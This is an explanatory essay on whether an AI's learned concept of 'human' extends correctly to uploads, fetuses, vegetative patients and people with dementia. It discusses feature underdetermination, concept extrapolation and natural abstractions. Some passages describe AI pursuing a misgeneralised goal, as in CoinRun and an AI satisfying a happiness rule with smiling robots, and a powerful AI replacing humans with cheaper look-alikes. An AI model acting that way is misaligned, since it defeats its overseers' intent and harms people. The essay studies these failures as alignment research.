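# Can a learned concept of "human" correctly cover uploads, brain emulations and borderline beings?

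## The question and the beings it concerns

An AI system instructed to protect, obey or benefit humans needs a concept of what a human is. Usually nobody writes a definition for it. Modern systems learn their concepts from examples, mostly text and pictures made by people, and nearly every human in this data is a living, born member of the species with a human mind. Philosophers have argued for decades about harder cases, such as embryos and fetuses, patients who have permanently lost consciousness, and computer copies of human brains, which do not exist yet but which some researchers hope to build. Would a concept learned from examples of ordinary people classify these beings correctly, and is there a correct way to classify them? The problem belongs partly to machine learning and partly to old disputes in metaphysics and ethics.

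Robots already work under rules about humans. In 2009 roboticists could still dismiss Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human, because the laws are in English: "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that language models have since made it possible to steer a robot with rules in plain English. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 53 robots that worked under such rules for seven months in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. A language model proposed tasks for the robots and then screened them. The first rule in its prompt was "A robot may not injure a human being", but the prompt did not define "human being". It did include some worked examples, in which the model rejects a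 request to pick up a person, citing that rule, and accepts a request to grab a teddy bear. For anything between a person and a teddy bear, the model had to rely on what it had learned beforehand.

Adding the full set of rules to the task-writing prompt raised the share of safe proposals from 18% to 70% in five scenes staged with things the robots should leave alone, including people. But an office contains few borderline cases of what counts as human.

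Suppose an AI system helps run a future hospital under the instruction "do not let any human come to harm". Its decisions might affect four borderline beings at once. A technician asks the system to wipe a server on which a copy of a former patient's brain is running. A doctor prescribes a pregnant woman a drug that would injure her ten-week fetus. Another doctor proposes to stop tube feeding for a patient in a permanent vegetative state, who is alive but, as philosophers usually describe the condition, has no mental life. And a woman who has lost her memory and character to dementia has caught pneumonia, which the staff could treat or leave untreated.

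If the system's category of "human" excludes the brain copy, wiping the server is routine maintenance and breaks no order, but if the category includes it, the same act is a killing and the system has to refuse. The other three cases work the same way. The word "any" doesn't help, because it covers only the beings already in the category. The instruction has no effect on how the system treats a being until the system has classified it. That classification can be implicit, since a system that wipes the server without comment has treated the copy as something other than a human.

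### The terms

A learned concept is a category that a system has acquired from examples or text. It shows both in how the system sorts cases and in how it acts on the sorting. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) draws the same distinction for concepts in general. Someone who has the concept of a metro can tell fairly reliably which things are metros, and a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. A concept can also be partly learned. The child may add positive numbers without a mistake but go wrong with negative ones, and a test made up entirely of positive numbers would not reveal this. A system that has learned "human" might also act inconsistently with its own sorting, for example by calling a brain copy human in conversation and deleting it an hour later.

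The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. The extension of "metro" includes the London and Munich metros but no buses. A being is borderline for the concept "human" if it has some of the features that go together in ordinary humans but lacks others. Examples are a vegetative patient, who has the body and DNA but not the mind, and a brain copy, which might have only the mind.

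A brain emulation is a computer process that reproduces the working of a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from a simulation, which produces the same outputs as the original by any means, whereas an emulation produces them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An upload is a brain emulation made from a particular person's brain in order to continue that person, so an emulation of a generic brain, assembled from many donors'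 scans, would not be an upload. Both are still hypothetical, and Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded even a fly.

A human organism is a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*, whatever its mental capacities, so newborn babies and coma patients are human organisms. A person is a being with certain mental capacities, such as self-awareness and reasoning, whatever its species or material. An intelligent Martian would therefore be a person but not a human organism. This use of "person" goes back to John Locke, who wrote of "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, defining a person by special mental properties is the most common approach, though some philosophers prefer a looser definition that includes any member of a kind whose healthy adults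 have those properties. Under that definition, newborn babies and coma patients are persons too.

Everyday speech uses "human" for both ideas. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, distinguishes a genetic sense, a member of the species, from a moral sense, a full member of the moral community. She applies this distinction to the traditional argument against abortion, which is that killing innocent human beings is wrong and fetuses are innocent human beings, so killing fetuses is wrong. The first premise is self-evident only in the moral sense, and the second is plainly true only in the genetic sense. If the argument uses one sense throughout, one of its premises assumes what is in dispute, and if it switches senses, the conclusion does not follow. An opponent of abortion can still try to connect the two senses by arguing that every human organism has full moral rights,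 but that claim needs its own defense. An instruction containing "human" can be ambiguous in the same way, since its writer may mean the moral sense and the system may have learned the genetic one.

Finally, a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Someone who tortures a dog wrongs the dog, whoever owns it, whereas a vandal who slashes a painting wrongs the painting's owner but not the painting. Similarly, the hospital's ownership of the server is a reason to keep it running for the hospital's sake, not the upload's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes a highest degree, full moral status, which carries a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it, even to benefit others. Most people grant full moral status to all infants and to adults with even severe cognitive impairments,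 provided they are capable of consciousness. There is no such agreement about fetuses or about humans incapable of consciousness.

### Three questions

"Is it human?" often stands in for two further questions: whether a being is the same individual as some earlier human, and whether it has moral status. The answers can differ for a single being. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a procedure that uploads a man named Dave and leaves his brain and body unharmed, resulting in two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers suggests it is natural to hold that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's possessions and friends, which makes DigiDave somebody else. DigiDave is also not a human organism, yet he presumably has some rights, and so has moral status. Each of these answers has its critics, and Chalmers himself is unsure whether an upload could be the original person. Even so, a system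 that stored only a yes or a no under "human" could not record that the answers differ.

The vegetative patient is nearly the reverse case. She is certainly a human organism. On the biological account, each of us is an organism and lasts as long as it does, so she is the same individual who fell ill. On the psychological account, our survival depends on memory, character and other mental links, so that individual no longer exists. Neither account by itself settles whether she has moral status.

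When an instruction concerns a particular individual, a system may have to decide whether someone is that individual. For example, a system told to "release the money only to Dave" would have to decide whether DigiDave counts as Dave if DigiDave asked for the money and knew all of Dave's passwords.

Dementia can cause a different confusion when families say that a relative is not the same person any more. The *Personal Identity* entry warns against interpreting this as a claim about whether she still exists. Someone who loses much of her memory, or whose character changes, may have become a different sort of person, but saying so assumes that she still exists. A system that has learned from many such remarks could easily miss this, and treat a comment about character as evidence that the earlier woman no longer exists and that her wishes no longer apply.

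| Being | Human organism? | Same individual as an earlier human? | Moral status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running upload | No | No on the biological account; yes on many psychological accounts, if it is conscious | Depends heavily on whether it is conscious |
| Ten-week fetus | Yes | There is no earlier human; the question is whether the later child is the same individual | No consensus |
| Patient in a permanent vegetative state | Yes | Yes on the biological account; no on the psychological account | No consensus |
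| Person whose memory and character dementia has erased | Yes | Yes on the biological account; doubtful on the psychological account | Full status, in most people's view |

### What "correctly" could mean

Engineers usually judge a learned concept by its accuracy, meaning how often the system's label agrees with the label in the data. They can't use accuracy to judge how the system classifies uploads. Freiesleben notes that even the best possible predictor has fixed answers only for inputs with some probability of occurring in the data, and a running upload currently has no probability of occurring there. Judging these classifications requires another standard, and there are at least four candidates.

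By the biological standard, a concept of "human" is correct if it covers all members of the human species and nothing else. This standard treats species as natural kinds, categories that exist independently of human goals. The usual example is the chemical elements. It is debatable whether species are as sharply defined as elements, but the standard clearly excludes the upload and includes the other three cases. It does not explain why anyone would want to protect exactly that set of beings.

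Under the usage standard, by contrast, a learned concept of "human" is correct if the system applies the word as people do. A major advantage of this standard is that engineers can measure it. Sermanet and colleagues tested a related concept by asking language models whether an instruction to a robot was undesirable in a given scene. They took human votes as the right answers and found at most 84.3% agreement. A laboratory could run the same kind of test on "is this a human?" But people can be collectively wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status, people have routinely denied that status to foreigners, racial minorities, women and the physically disabled. A system that had learned from them whom to protect would have learned the exclusions too. For uploads, there is also little usage to match outside fiction and philosophy.

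One remedy is to ask what people would conclude on reflection if they knew the facts and were not confused. Warren relies on this standard. She offers five rough marks of a person: consciousness, especially the capacity to feel pain; reasoning; self-motivated activity; the ability to communicate on indefinitely many topics; and self-awareness. She says a being need not have all five, but one with none of them is certainly not a person. She expects that even opponents of abortion, if they think it over, ought to accept the list. She also concedes that if they refused, the two sides' concepts might be irreconcilable and the dispute impossible to settle objectively. More than fifty years on, there is still no consensus about fetuses. This is some evidence that ideal reflection would fail to bring people together, though not proof, since very little of the actual debate takes place under ideal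 conditions. Where careful people reach opposite answers on reflection, the standard cannot determine whether a system is right or wrong.

The last standard is the moral one, under which a concept is correct if it picks out whoever matters morally. This is probably what most people who write a protective instruction want. It fits the word "human" awkwardly, because most people think dogs have some moral status, though nobody thinks they are human. Under a more workable version, a concept is correct if it covers every being that matters as much as an ordinary human does, and no others.

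A system can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. A system that counts all and only living members of the species makes no mistakes about the four beings in the hospital by the biological standard. But if Chalmers is right that a good enough upload would be conscious, the same system will let the technician delete a conscious being, which is a terrible mistake by the moral standard. A system that uses Warren's list instead would exclude the fetus and the vegetative patient, and would include the upload, assuming it is conscious and can reason. Warren wrote in 1973 that citizens of the next century should be ready to recognise self-aware computers as people. This system is wrong about three of the four beings by the biological standard, but right about those three by the moral standard if Warren is right. If John Noonan, whose argument against abortion she was answering,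 is right, the system makes at least one grave mistake, because he held that anyone conceived by human beings is human and that killing an embryo is wrong for the same reason as killing any other human.

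## How a category learned from ordinary cases is applied to a new one

Each of the four standards gives a sense in which a classification could be right, but none predicts how a system will classify a being unlike any it learned from. That depends on the examples and how the system learns from them. A toy learner with four features can show how the difficulty arises.

### Features, weights and a threshold

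A classifier is a program that assigns things to categories based on features, which are facts about each thing written as numbers. Suppose a classifier for "human" uses four features: a living human body, a human genome, human parents and a human mind. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so an ordinary adult is 1111. Suppose also that everything else in the data, such as chairs, trees and teddy bears, is 0000.

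The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × body + w₂ × genome + w₃ × parents + w₄ × mind

If the score is above a threshold, here 0.5, the classifier answers "human".

Learning means finding the weights. A simple procedure starts with all four at zero, so the program gives an adult a score of 0. The right answer is 1, so the error is 1, and the program raises the weight of every feature the adult has by a fraction of the error, say, a tenth. Each weight is now 0.1 and the adult scores 0.4. The error is now 0.6, so each weight goes up by 0.06, and the adult scores 0.64. After enough rounds, the score is very close to 1 and each weight is very close to 0.25. The chairs and trees never change the weights, because all their features are zero and they already score 0, which is correct. A large neural network works out its own features from pixels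 or words and has far more weights, but it also learns by adjusting them to reduce error.

This learner draws a boundary through the space of possible cases, with humans on one side. Psychologists have proposed other ways people might represent a category, and *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) reviews them alongside image classifiers. A prototype learner stores something like the average member of each category and assigns a new case to the closest average. An exemplar learner stores individual examples and compares the new case with those. Exemplars take more storage, but they work better for a category like "chair", whose members vary so much that the average describes few of them well.

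All three kinds of learner give an answer for every possible case. A weighted sum falls on one side of the threshold or the other, and some prototype or exemplar is always the closest, even if it is very far away. Ties are possible, but a program needs some way to break them too. Mueller gives an example from image recognition. A popular set of 1,000 training categories includes more than 100 types of dog but no category for "dog". A classifier trained on it will therefore label an unfamiliar dog as some breed, such as Chesapeake Bay retriever, which makes the classifier look far more certain than is justified.

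*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the main theories of why learning works assume that new cases resemble the training cases. Under that assumption, one can often prove that a learner will rarely make mistakes. There is generally no such guarantee for cases of a different kind.

Engineers can let a classifier decline to answer. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents a learning algorithm that may abstain, and proves that it does so only on hard examples, where either label is almost equally likely to be correct. Abstaining might suit fetuses, since the people supplying labels would disagree about whether they are human. It is less clear that it suits uploads, because nobody has labelled any and a classifier can give a confident answer about a kind of case that was absent from its training data.

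### Several rules, one set of examples

The training procedure above ended with the weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), or the equal-weights rule. This rule gives every adult a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0, so it makes no mistakes. But the weights (0, 0, 0, 1), which count only the mind, do just as well. If the program had started with this mind-only rule, it would have found no errors and changed nothing.

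The equal-weights and mind-only rules give the same results for adults and chairs, so no test on those cases could tell them apart. An upload, assuming it has a human mind, is coded 0001. It scores 0.25 under the equal-weights rule, which excludes it, and 1 under the mind-only rule, which includes it. A ten-week fetus is coded 1110 because it has everything on the list except a mind. The equal-weights rule includes it with a score of 0.75, while the mind-only rule excludes it with a score of 0.

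This is underdetermination, where several rules fit all the examples seen but disagree about new cases. More varied examples can eliminate some of these rules, but more than one may remain. Suppose someone adds newborn babies to the data, codes them 1110 because they can't yet reason or recognise themselves, and labels them human. The mind-only rule gives a newborn 0, so the new data rule it out. The equal-weights rule still fits, but so does an "either-way" rule with the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6), under which either a human body with its genome and parents, or a human mind, is enough to count as human.

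| Being | Features | Equal-weights rule | Mind-only rule | Either-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1111 | 1.00, human | 1.00, human | 1.20, human |
| Chair | 0000 | 0.00, not human | 0.00, not human | 0.00, not human |
| Newborn | 1110 | 0.75, human | 0.00, not human | 0.60, human |
| Ten-week fetus | 1110 | 0.75, human | 0.00, not human | 0.60, human |
| Upload | 0001 | 0.25, not human | 1.00, human | 0.60, human |

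The surviving rules still disagree about the upload. To classify newborns correctly, a rule's first three weights must add up to more than 0.5, and an adult then passses with any positive weight on the mind. The examples therefore do not determine that weight, which is the upload's entire score, and adding a million more newborns would not change this.

The newborn example seems to settle how to classify the fetus, but only because both have the code 1110. A permanently vegetative patient has the same code, so any rule expressed in these four features must classify all three alike. If a fifth feature records whether the being has been born, the newborn becomes 11101 and the fetus 11100, and the learner can again classify the fetus either way.

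When several rules fit the examples equally well, the choice between them often depends on an engineering decision that nobody thought of as being about uploads. For example, the training procedure above aims for a score of exactly 1. If it runs until both the adult and the newborn score 1, the first three weights must add up to 1, so the weight for the mind must be 0 and every upload is excluded. A procedure that stops as soon as all the examples are on the right side of the threshold could stop at the either-way rule, which includes uploads.

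The choice of features matters just as much. If the data again contain only adults and chairs, but the mind is recorded as four features instead of one, say memory, reasoning, language and self-awareness, there are seven features in total. Starting from zero, the same procedure again gives them equal weights, now one seventh each, and the threshold is still half the total. The upload has four of the seven features and scores about 0.57, so it is classified as human. The fetus has three and scores about 0.43, so it isn't. Both answers have flipped, though the beings, the labels and the method of learning are the same. A prototype learner that counts differences flips as well. The upload still differs from an adult in three features, but it now differs from a chair in four instead of one, so it is closer to the adult.

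(This seven-feature rule would reject newborns, so it wouldn't survive if they were in the data. But splitting the mind's 0.6 in the either-way rule into four weights of 0.15 gives a seven-feature rule that includes newborns and uploads alike.)

Nobody builds a classifier by listing four features and giving them equal weight, but networks that learn their own features face the same ambiguity, and people usually can't see which features they have learned. For example, *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a data set of lung X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can do well on these images by detecting the drain, but it then does worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

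Google DeepMind (2025) found a milder version of this when it asked people and vision models to pick the odd one out of three pictures. In one set, most people chose the starfish, while most of the models chose a cat because they relied more on background colour and texture. A learner can therefore use different features from the ones people use. The difference may matter only in unusual cases, since either set of features can give the right answer in ordinary ones.

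### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the general problem model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, defines it as a change in conditions so great that once-valid definitions and concepts no longer hold. It argues that human concepts outside mathematics refer to bundles of features that happen to occur together. When the features no longer occur together, the label fits less well.

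Franklin and colleagues use death as their main example. People could once define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart was easy to check and was always followed by permanent unresponsiveness and then decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient out of bed the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors now define death by the state of the brain instead, and Franklin and colleagues expect that definition will have to change too if doctors ever learn to reconstruct brains.

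"Living member of the species" and "being with a human mind" pick out almost exactly the same beings in ordinary data, so nobody needs to say which one they mean. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures this kind of overlap with the spurious ratio, the share of cases on which an unintended rule agrees with the intended one. At a ratio of 1, the data can't distinguish the two rules. At 0.5, for a yes-or-no question, the unintended rule is no better than guessing. For a species rule and a mind rule, the ratio would be very close to 1 in ordinary data and 0 among uploads.

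People may see that a concept has splintered without knowing what should replace it. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong says that some concepts have one successor and others have several. Physicists found a clear successor to the old concept of energy when relativity arrived, but "temperature" has at least two. One is a physical quantity defined by how energy changes with entropy, and the other is the feeling of hot and cold that neuroscientists study. "Human" seems more like temperature, given Warren's distinction between its genetic and moral senses.

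Armstrong doesn't think this makes the task hopeless. He points out that the line "all men are created equal" was written without women in mind, yet leads fairly directly to votes for women. He counts this as successfully extending a moral concept to a case its authors got wrong or ignored. The example is good but slightly easy, since nearly everybody now agrees about the answer. With embryos, people on each side of the dispute can claim that theirs is the faithful extension of the principle of equality.

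### Generating the rival rules

Armstrong's remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to a new setting while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. In the versions that he and others have tried, the system learns several rules that all fit the labels, instead of just one as an ordinary learner does. It then looks for new cases where the rules disagree. When it finds one, it asks a person which rule is right or acts in a way acceptable under all of them. In the toy example, the system would keep both the equal-weights rule and the either-way rule, find that they disagree about 0001, and ask about the upload before letting anyone wipe the server.

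Aligned AI, where Armstrong later worked, tried this on images. In an old and probably untrue story, a Pentagon program meant to detect tanks in forests learned to detect the weather instead. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, recreated the mistake by training an image classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. The classifier separated the training images perfectly, but it sorted new images, in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated, largely by brightness. Their algorithm then used the new images, without labels, to propose a second rule. A person could see that this rule was tracking tanks from just the two images on which the rules disagreed most strongly. Leask and colleagues report that the second rule then classified the new images correctly, but they give no accuracy figures and few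 details of the method.

Lee, Yao and Finn had published a fuller account of a similar idea in 2022. They start by defining the set of all rules whose error on the training data is below some small number. Any two rules in this set make nearly the same predictions on data of that kind, so more of the same data can't separate them. Their method, DivDis, trains a single network with two or more "heads", each of which gives its own answer. The training reduces the sum of two main quantities:

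- each head's error on the labelled examples
- the mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled examples of the new kind, which measures how well one head's answers predict another's

Reducing the mutual information pushes the heads towards different features. Rewarding them only for disagreeing would not have been enough, because one head could then reverse the other's answers on the new images while using the same feature. After training, the system picks out the new images on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the system keeps whichever head got the most right.

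The hardest tests removed every training example that could have distinguished between the rules. In one, all the training images showed waterbirds on water and land birds on land, so a classifier could score perfectly on them using only the background. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each system handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%. Two networks trained separately to encourage them to learn different things reached 34.8% between them, which is worse than guessing. Separate networks tend to rely on the same simple feature. In the tests with perfectly linked features, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two methods that had 128.

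These numbers are impressive, but the method relied on unlabelled images in which the usual features did not occur together, such as images of waterbirds on land. The equivalent for "human" would be a collection of running uploads, and none exist. A system might use written descriptions instead, since people have written at length about uploads and fetuses, but the result would then depend on what those descriptions emphasise.

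In the AXRP interview, Armstrong makes a related point with images that show one handwritten digit above another. Two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is a feature that would work just as well. Which features are worth separating depends on the images that come later. Dividing top from bottom is useful if new images put a zero above a one, but a different division is needed if they join the left half of one digit to the right half of another. So a system that has only seen cases that distinguish fetuses from adults might never propose the rule that matters for uploads.

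The learner could also need too many answers to identify the right rule. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) works out how many labels a learner needs to find the intended rule among several that fit. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so choosing among eight rules takes at least three answers, and three are enough if each question halves the remaining rules. In the worst case, the learner has to ask about every ambiguous case separately. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 kinds of being, and the data with adults and chairs covers two of them. If the other 14 can be labeled "human" or "not human" in any combination, 2¹⁴ (16,384) rules fit the data. Learning that uploads are human would then reveal nothing about fetuses, and the learner would need all 14 answers.

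Armstrong believes that a system with a good model of the world would find only a few of those 16,384 rules simple enough to consider, and that one close to the intended meaning would be among the first. He says he hasn't proved this. His view is related to the idea of natural abstraction, that the structure of the world favours certain categories. If he is right, the system might need only a handful of questions to learn which rule a person has in mind. But the person may not have one. Someone who wrote "do not let any human come to harm" with hospital patients in mind may have no settled view about uploads.

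### From images to actions

An AI agent can go wrong in the same way, by pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is a video game called CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward.

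In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, only slightly more often than a program that just kept moving right at random angles (55.50%). In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it.

A concept extrapolation algorithm then explored 50 of the new levels without reward and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to going right and getting the coin. A person looked at one typical picture of each and chose the coin. With that one bit of information and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A cautious version, which received no human help and tried to satisfy the average of the two goals, got the coin 65.42% of the time.

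The cautious agent is the closest thing in these experiments to a system that protects a being because it might be human. Caution is easy in CoinRun because an agent can usually pick up the coin and then continue to the right. Similarly, a hospital system could keep the upload's server running while caring for its patients, if it had enough electricity for both. Averaging is less helpful when the candidate rules conflict, as they might if the server and a ventilator needed the same backup generator.

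More varied training can also fix CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find it anywhere in the level. Adding a few newborns and coma patients to the data may not do the same for "human". Moving the coin even slightly separates the goal of reaching it from the goal of reaching the end of the level, because an agent that runs past the coin loses the reward. Newborns are examples of a human body without a fully developed mind, so they don't show how to classify an upload, which has the mind without the body.

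Progress since then has been slow. The algorithm in the CoinRun experiment is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues describe success in one test environment as "a good start". In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) now calls the wider problem value generalisation, and lists solutions to its three components among the things a small research team would produce if it received grants or investment. Nobody has yet shown the approach working on a concept as rich as "human".

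### Which feature a language model picks up

Language models are the systems most likely to receive an instruction about humans today, and they can learn a pattern from examples in the prompt. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what they learn when two features of the examples always occur together. The study showed a model up to 40 choices that an imaginary user had made between two AI tools. For example, the user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. These choices would fit a preference for avoiding harm and a preference for formal language equally well.

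The test question then swapped the styles. The model had to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The score was how often its prediction followed the moral value, and random guessing would score 50%.

The nine models tested followed the underlying value in only 30% of cases, and each scored below chance. Going from 5 examples to 40 made almost no difference, as one would expect if all the examples are ambiguous in the same way. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because their written reasoning kept mentioning the style. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the rate to only 33%.

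The examples are ambiguous, and some people do choose software for its manner, so it doesn't follow that the models were wrong 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. They did check that people could match the options to the values, and participants who were told which value the user preferred predicted the intended choice in 91% of cases. The models had to infer the value, so that figure isn't a human score on the same task. The study also tested learning from a prompt, which may differ from what a model learns in training, and the models it used, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are now old. The instruction result is harder to explain away, because there the models were told what to look for and still mostly followed the style.

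The experiments described here used tanks, birds, coins and styles of speech. None tested the concept of a human, so we can't assume their percentages apply to uploads or fetuses. They do show that learners can fit their examples perfectly and still settle on a feature nobody intended, and that people can sometimes correct this with little effort once they know the candidate rules.

It is unclear which feature a learner would find easiest to use for "human". Photographs show bodies but not minds, so a vision system might well learn a rule that excludes uploads. A text-only system has no access to bodies, so an upload that typed like the person it came from would look exactly like a human being to it.

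## Whether "human" has a boundary for a learner to find

The toy learner in the previous section had no reason to prefer one rule to another if both fitted the examples. Real learners do have preferences. If the world itself favours one way of grouping things, a capable learner might settle on our concept of a human without asking thousands of questions. The hopeful argument goes like this:

1. Things in the world fall into clusters, whose members share many features.
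2. Systems that are good at prediction form concepts that match these clusters.
3. Humans are one of the clusters.
4. So a capable system will have our concept of a human, and will apply it to new beings as we would.

The first three steps are fairly plausible. They don't establish the last one, because two systems can share a concept and still disagree about its unusual cases.

### Why a learner might share our concepts

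Clusters are useful because a few features let you guess the rest. If something has feathers, it probably also has a beak and lays eggs. If someone at a bus stop has a human face, you can be almost certain that they have a human genome, had human parents and can remember yesterday. If these features came in every combination equally often, seeing a human face wouldn't help you predict a human genome, and nobody would need a word for things that have both.

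John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has developed this idea into the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides it into three claims. The first is that many different kinds of minds in our world will converge on roughly the same categories, or abstractions. The second is that these are mostly the categories humans already use. The third is that they come from the information about a thing that is still relevant far away from it.

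Only the last claim has mathematics behind it. A water bottle contains a huge number of particles, but someone who wants to pick it up needs only about six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. Each molecule's jiggling affects its neighbours, but noise soon drowns it out. According to Wentworth's "telephone theorem", in a world like ours, where things directly affect only what is nearby, information stays relevant over a very long distance only if each region passes it on to the next almost perfectly. The rest disappears, like most of a message whispered down a long line of children. Any mind that predicts or influences distant things has only the surviving information to work with, so different minds should end up with similar categories.

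Children learn words quickly, which is some evidence for this. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. But a picture made of a million black or white dots could take 2^1,000,000 forms, and a learner open to every possible way of labelling them would have to see practically all of them. (The learner with 14 ambiguous kinds of being had the same problem on a tiny scale.) So babies must start with strong expectations about what sort of thing gets a word, and adults must share these expectations or they could not teach anyone to talk. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, adds that neural networks can memorise images of random dots with random labels, but this takes them longer than learning from real images.

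Both facts suggest that real categories are easier to learn than arbitrary ones, but neither shows that babies and neural networks find the same categories easy. The vision models picked out the cat where people picked out the starfish, which suggests that people and networks sometimes find different categories easy. Wentworth says in the interview that his mathematics does not yet address which minds will converge.

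Wentworth is still fairly confident in the hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he gives perhaps a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is basically right to reject it. If Yudkowsky is right, a powerful AI system that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own alien category of "humans". It would replace us with things that fit this category and need fewer resources, but that we would not call human.

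Humans form a very clear cluster. Any two living people are far more similar to each other than either is to a chimpanzee, and nothing alive today falls in between.

### The centre of a cluster and its edge

Suppose a single number measured how human-like a thing is. Scores are normally distributed around 0 for non-humans and around 10 for humans, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. One learner counts everything above 4 as human, and another counts everything above 6. If half the population is human, the two learners disagree about only one case in roughly 30,000. They also agree exactly on the average human score and how much human scores vary. But if uploads score 5, the learners disagree about every upload.

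Wentworth accepts that clusters have unclear edges. In the AXRP interview, he says that nobody can draw a clean line between fish and everything else, and that this is fine because we can still say precisely what the average fish is like and how fish vary. That is enough for most uses of a word, but not for an instruction to protect every human, because the system then has to decide how to treat borderline beings.

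An essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* compares asking which beings count as human lives to asking what a mountain's area is. A mountain has one height above sea level, but its area depends on where people agree it stops.

The edge of "human" may seem much sharper than the edge of a mountain only because of which beings happen to exist. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Nonperson Predicates* is about how to tell that a computer model of someone is not itself a person. A commenter on the post argues that the boundary between people and non-people looks sharper today than it is, because many of the beings that would fall in between don't exist. The commenter's short list of exceptions includes chimpanzees, cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) and Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged American woman whose husband and parents fought in court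 over her feeding tube.

Human ancestry is another example. An unbroken chain of parents and children leads from any living person back to an ancestor we share with chimpanzees, and from that ancestor down to any living chimpanzee. Every child in the chain was much like its parents. The boundary around humans looks obvious because the animals in between are dead, and if they were all alive now, nobody could say where the humans stopped.

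New beings could fill the gap again, and the natural boundary would then depend on which ones people made. Armstrong illustrates this by imagining a world full of new animals that waddle, swim well and live in the cold. Most of them are mammals, and all can breed with penguins. Penguins would then belong with these animals instead of with sparrows, even though penguins themselves hadn't changed.

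The same could happen to uploads. If millions of people replaced more and more of their brains with electronics, beings would exist at every score from 5 to 10. The largest gap would then be between 0 and 5, and the natural cluster of humans would include uploads. If companies instead sold millions of chatbots that imitated particular people more and more closely, the chatbots would fill the scores from 0 to 5. The largest gap would then be between 5 and 10, and uploads would be grouped with other software, even though the uploads themselves would be the same in both cases.

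Armstrong worries that a powerful AI system could create the new cases itself. A rule that neatly separates existing things can fail badly on things such a system could build. For example, if the rule defined happy humans by their smiles and hormones, tiny robots with painted smiles and a few hormones around the processor might qualify.

Wentworth's side has a reasonable answer to the point about new beings. The hypothesis is that different minds in the same world will converge, and their categories can still change as the world does. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would form one soon after arriving somewhere snowy, and so would an AI system. If uploads became common, people and AI systems might revise "human" in the same way. But this doesn't help a system that has to decide what to do with the first upload, and whoever wrote the system's instructions might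 not have approved of the revision.

### Categories that depend on a purpose

Even for things that already exist, the best grouping can depend on what someone wants to know. Filan raises the case of whales, which some biblical texts describe as fish. Wentworth replies that whales are at the edge of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster. Someone studying body shape will learn more by treating a whale as a fish. Biologists mostly care about genes and metabolism, so they do better to classify it by ancestry, as a mammal. Both groupings are natural, and he doesn't think they exclude each other. The online essay *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* similarly grants that ancient sailors had a legitimate reason to want one word for salmon, sharks and dolphins.

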